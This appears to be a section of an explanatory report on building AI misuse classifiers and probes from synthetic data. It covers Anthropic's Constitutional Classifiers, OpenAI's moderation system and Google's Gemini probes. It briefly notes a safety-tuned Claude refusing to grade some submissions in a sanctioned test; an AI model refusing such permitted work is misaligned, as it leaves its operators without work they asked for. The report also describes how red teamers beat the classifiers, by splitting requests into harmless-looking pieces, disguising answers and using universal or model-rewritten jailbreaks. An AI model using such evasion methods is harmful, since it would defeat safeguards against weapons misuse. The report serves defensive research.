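Despite these problems, AI companies use detectors trained largely on synthetic data, and a few have withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people paid to defeat them. The best documented are Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

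The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need help with nearly all of them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful.

### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. High-school chemistry, for example, is on the allowed list. Anthropic turned the rules into training data in several steps:

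1. A helpful-only model wrote prompts for each category in the rules, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removed accidental refusals, which even helpful-only models sometimes produce.
3. The team varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes.
4. For an early prototype, a helpful-only model also wrote new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreak methods.
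5. The team added harmless text from outside contractors, and used no real user traffic for this purpose.

One classifier screens each prompt. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of the paper to protect the system.

The classifiers became much worse at stopping attacks when the researchers left out the synthetic examples based on the rules for allowed content, even though a fixed pool of other harmless text remained. Including the examples improved robustness by over 40%. The researchers think the classifiers learn from them where the boundary between allowed and prohibited content lies. Authorship may also have contributed. Without the examples, a larger share of the generator's text was harmful, so the generator's style became a better clue to the label. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

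### Tests of two different versions

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as a helpful-only model's typical answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required the same detail as the helpful-only model, no report succeeded on more than five.

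However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical. A detector that blocks this much traffic is hard to evade regardless of its training data.

The researchers then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons, using a smaller model, more training data and a longer list of allowed content. They tested it on jailbreaks that they had assembled automatically from known and new techniques. Claude refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance, and they required 23.7% more computation. But they wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

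People had tested a version that was too strict to use, while the practical version had faced only synthetic attacks. The held-out attacks used techniques missing from the training data, which made the test more demanding. But the researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the detection thresholds, so the result may be slightly too favorable.

The researchers also took a random 10% of the prompts from the red-teaming program and checked how often each system gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer. Claude without classifiers did so for about 14% of them, and the prototype for 0.5%. An updated version of the prototype did so even less often, while refusing only about 1.74% of real traffic. This is good evidence that what the classifiers learned from synthetic attacks carried over to human ones. It isn't conclusive, because the participants had been trying to beat the prototype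 and might have found other weaknesses if they had attacked the updated version.

### How much data, and which kind

At least for classifiers built from large language models, more synthetic training data improved robustness considerably, and using more kinds of variation in the data generally helped too.

The machine-made attacks from step 4 improved the prototype, but the researchers left them out of the practical version. The process also produced supposedly harmless examples that were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels less reliable. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. The Lincoln Laboratory team took a similar precaution by testing its attacks on real machines.

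Classifiers built from a base model did better than those built from a safety-tuned version of the same model, even with identical training data. The researchers suspect that safety tuning had already trained the model to judge harm in ways that conflicted with the rules. For example, it might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful when the rules covered only chemical weapons. Classifiers built from a helpful-only version also did worse than those built from the base model.

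### Later breaks

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline.

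*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that further testing of a system with the original design found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five questions. Four of them worked on every question. The attackers took advantage of the fact that one classifier checked only the prompt and the other checked only the answer. They could split a request into harmless-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer.

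Anthropic's main remedy was a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. To cut costs, Anthropic then added a first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to this larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a small detector that uses Claude's internal activations.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
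| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system. No attack got it to answer all eight questions, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation.

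The final system is probably more robust than the original design, but the counts are too small to prove it. At the original design's rate, red teamers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If every query had the same independent chance of success, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the final system and the two-stage one is even less certain.

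A bounty program can also miss universal jailbreaks. No participant in the program found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer in as much detail as an unguarded model, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute has reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers and for the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.

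All four systems learned from synthetic data based on written rules, so better attack data probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The biggest change was in the information the classifiers received. This suggests the original system's worst weaknesses came more from its design than from unrealistic training examples. The researchers still list data closer to real traffic among the ways to improve the classifiers.

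The training data may not have been entirely synthetic. For one test, the researchers used about 7,000 conversations from red teamers whose conversations they had never used to train the classifiers. This wording suggests they had trained on conversations from other red teamers.

### Why weapons are a favorable case

These results are strong evidence that synthetic attacks can be useful. They are much weaker evidence about attacks from safety-tuned models, because Anthropic used a helpful-only generator. Nobody has published a version of the same classifiers trained on a safety-tuned model's output or on real attacks, so the size of any difference is unknown.

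The classifiers' task is also easier because their subject is chemistry. An attack succeeds only if the answer contains particular technical information, however the attacker words the request, so a classifier that reads the answer can look for that information even if it has never seen the attacker's style. By contrast, a friendly letter written for a scammer may be identical to a harmless one. Anthropic could also define forbidden chemistry fairly precisely, which is harder to do for fraud or political manipulation.

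Paid red teamers are an imperfect substitute for real attackers, and in some ways their task was easier. During the public demo, they learned at once from a grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo, when in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained as attacks changed. But the original program paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to look for anything better. A government or a well-funded group could also spend far longer on the problem.

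Red teaming measures how hard a system is to beat, not the share of real misuse it catches. Anthropic hasn't published a false negative rate for real attempts to get help with weapons. Such attempts are presumably so rare and hard to confirm that Anthropic may not be able to estimate the rate.

### A perfect score on harmless prompts

A different Anthropic classifier shows how a synthetic test can miss problems in real traffic. The company worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, to detect conversations about building such weapons. The agency couldn't share classified information and Anthropic couldn't share users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts. Anthropic reported that it caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team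 up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the synthetic prompts as training data too, though Anthropic's account mentions them only for testing.

The perfect score on harmless prompts is weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags them wrongly. Anthropic reports an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which implies that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of 80.

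On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic's hierarchical summarization system, the monitor described earlier, classified them as harmless when it reviewed several flagged conversations together. Anthropic says real conversations often fall into gray areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

The classifier also caught real red-teaming prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says it works well in use but gives no error rates for real traffic, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy it lost.

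### What real traffic added to OpenAI's moderation system

Unlike the newer reports, OpenAI's 2022 moderation project separately measured how much a detector gained from synthetic data and from real data. The gains described earlier for hate, self-harm and graphic violence were part of a larger experiment with eight categories of harm.

Markov and colleagues also trained versions of each detector with 100,000 unlabeled texts from real traffic. They trained a second network to distinguish real traffic from the other data, and trained the detector to represent texts in a way that made this difficult. This discourages the detector from relying on features that reveal a text's source.

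The table averages the eight categories' scores on real traffic, using the same precision-recall measure as before.

| Labeled training data | Labeled data only | With unlabeled real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| The above, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| All of the above, plus 60,000 real examples | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Synthetic examples raised the average by about 0.07, and labeled real examples then raised it by another 0.26. Even unlabeled real traffic helped the original detector about twice as much as the synthetic examples did. Once the detector had that traffic, adding synthetic examples made almost no difference on average, though it helped some categories and hurt others.

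Besides the problem with template sentences, GPT-3 wrote much worse than current models do, so this comparison is somewhat unfair to synthetic data. The researchers also didn't train a detector on the public and real examples alone, so the table can't show whether the synthetic examples were still useful at the end.

The quality of the synthetic examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers generated twice as many examples as they already had and labeled them by what the prompt had requested, the detector got worse. They had better results with rare categories when they gave the generator a few existing harmful examples and had people label its output. The real examples helped partly because the team chose them well. In a separate experiment, three rounds of about 2,000 examples chosen by active learning improved the detector more in every category than the same number chosen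 at random.

### Google's mixture of sources

A developer with plenty of real harmless traffic but few real attacks can combine real and synthetic data, as Google did for its cyber misuse detectors. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the training data included real user prompts, as well as short attacks and harmless security questions that experts selected and labeled. Both the harmful and the harmless longer conversations were synthetic, so the detectors couldn't identify attacks just by recognizing machine-written text.

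The table shows how often two detectors missed different kinds of attacks. One is the probe the researchers chose for further study, and the other is Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to look for misuse.

| Attacks in the test | Kind used to train the probe? | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks selected by experts | Yes | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Synthetic conversations | Yes | 26.3% | 13.5% |
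| Requests inside very long prompts | No | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreak techniques | No | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did best on two kinds of attack it had never trained on, so unfamiliar attacks aren't always harder to catch. Its design helped, since a simpler probe trained on the same short prompts missed 99.1% of attacks inside long prompts.

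The last row is relevant to the worry that models write only mild or clumsy attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the experts' attacks, and another model checked that each rewritten prompt still led to a harmful answer. The probe missed over 40% of the rewritten prompts. If Google used the ordinary version of Gemini, a safety-tuned model can write attacks that are hard to detect, at least when experts supply the idea.

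These findings informed the detectors that Google now runs for Gemini users. However, none of the test attacks are described as coming from real attackers, so the miss rates, like Anthropic's red-teaming results, don't measure real misuse.

### When more synthetic data stops helping

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested whether a developer without much real data can make up for it by generating more. It used probes for high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four current open models wrote up to 590 training examples for each probe.

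Probes for harmful replies came within a few hundredths of the best AUROC they reached with synthetic data after only 80 examples. When the synthetic examples were written to match a particular test set, AUROC leveled off at 0.84 to 0.96 across the three subjects as more were added, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for probes trained on examples from the same source as the test set.

Better instructions for the generator raised AUROC by up to 0.23 when a language model wrote them after reading examples from the test set's source. A developer with a few real attacks may do better to show them to the model writing the instructions than to add them to thousands of synthetic ones.

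Checkervarty's experiment overstates the advantage of real attacks over synthetic ones. Its "real" examples come from the same datasets as the test examples, and some of those datasets pair harmful replies with refusals written from a template. The gap therefore shows the benefit of training on data that matches the test data, regardless of who wrote the training data.

Whether a developer needs many kinds of synthetic example depends on what the detector has to recognize. When the training data included no synthetic examples of the kind being tested, probes for harmful replies still achieved 90% of the usual gain in AUROC, but probes for instruction following achieved only about two thirds. A developer can check this before deployment by training on one kind of synthetic example and testing on the others.

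*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a similar limit. Its probe was trained on about a quarter of the available data, and adding more didn't improve it. The larger classifiers in the 2025 study did keep improving with more data, so the limit depends partly on the detector.

### Who can use these methods

Anthropic's method depends on a helpful-only model at almost every step, from writing the examples to judging whether a jailbreak worked. An outside developer who wants to copy the method needs a substitute for that model at each of those steps.

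A safety-tuned model can refuse even when it is used only as a judge. In the public demo, Claude graded participants' answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. The effect was small in this case, since Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of all grades. But someone who uses a safety-tuned model to check thousands of synthetic attacks could lose some of the most harmful ones to refusals.

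Large AI companies can train helpful-only models and see real traffic. Most other developers can do neither, so they rely more on synthetic attacks but have less access to the best models for generating them. Anthropic has given government red teamers helpful-only versions of its models and access to its classifiers' scores, but these arrangements are for testing Anthropic's safeguards and don't help other companies build their own.

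Smaller developers can instead use an uncensored model, or train their own helpful-only model on public data as Ko and colleagues did, though either may write worse attacks than a leading company's internal model. Those with a few dozen real examples can have several commercial models write more, as Sangfor did.
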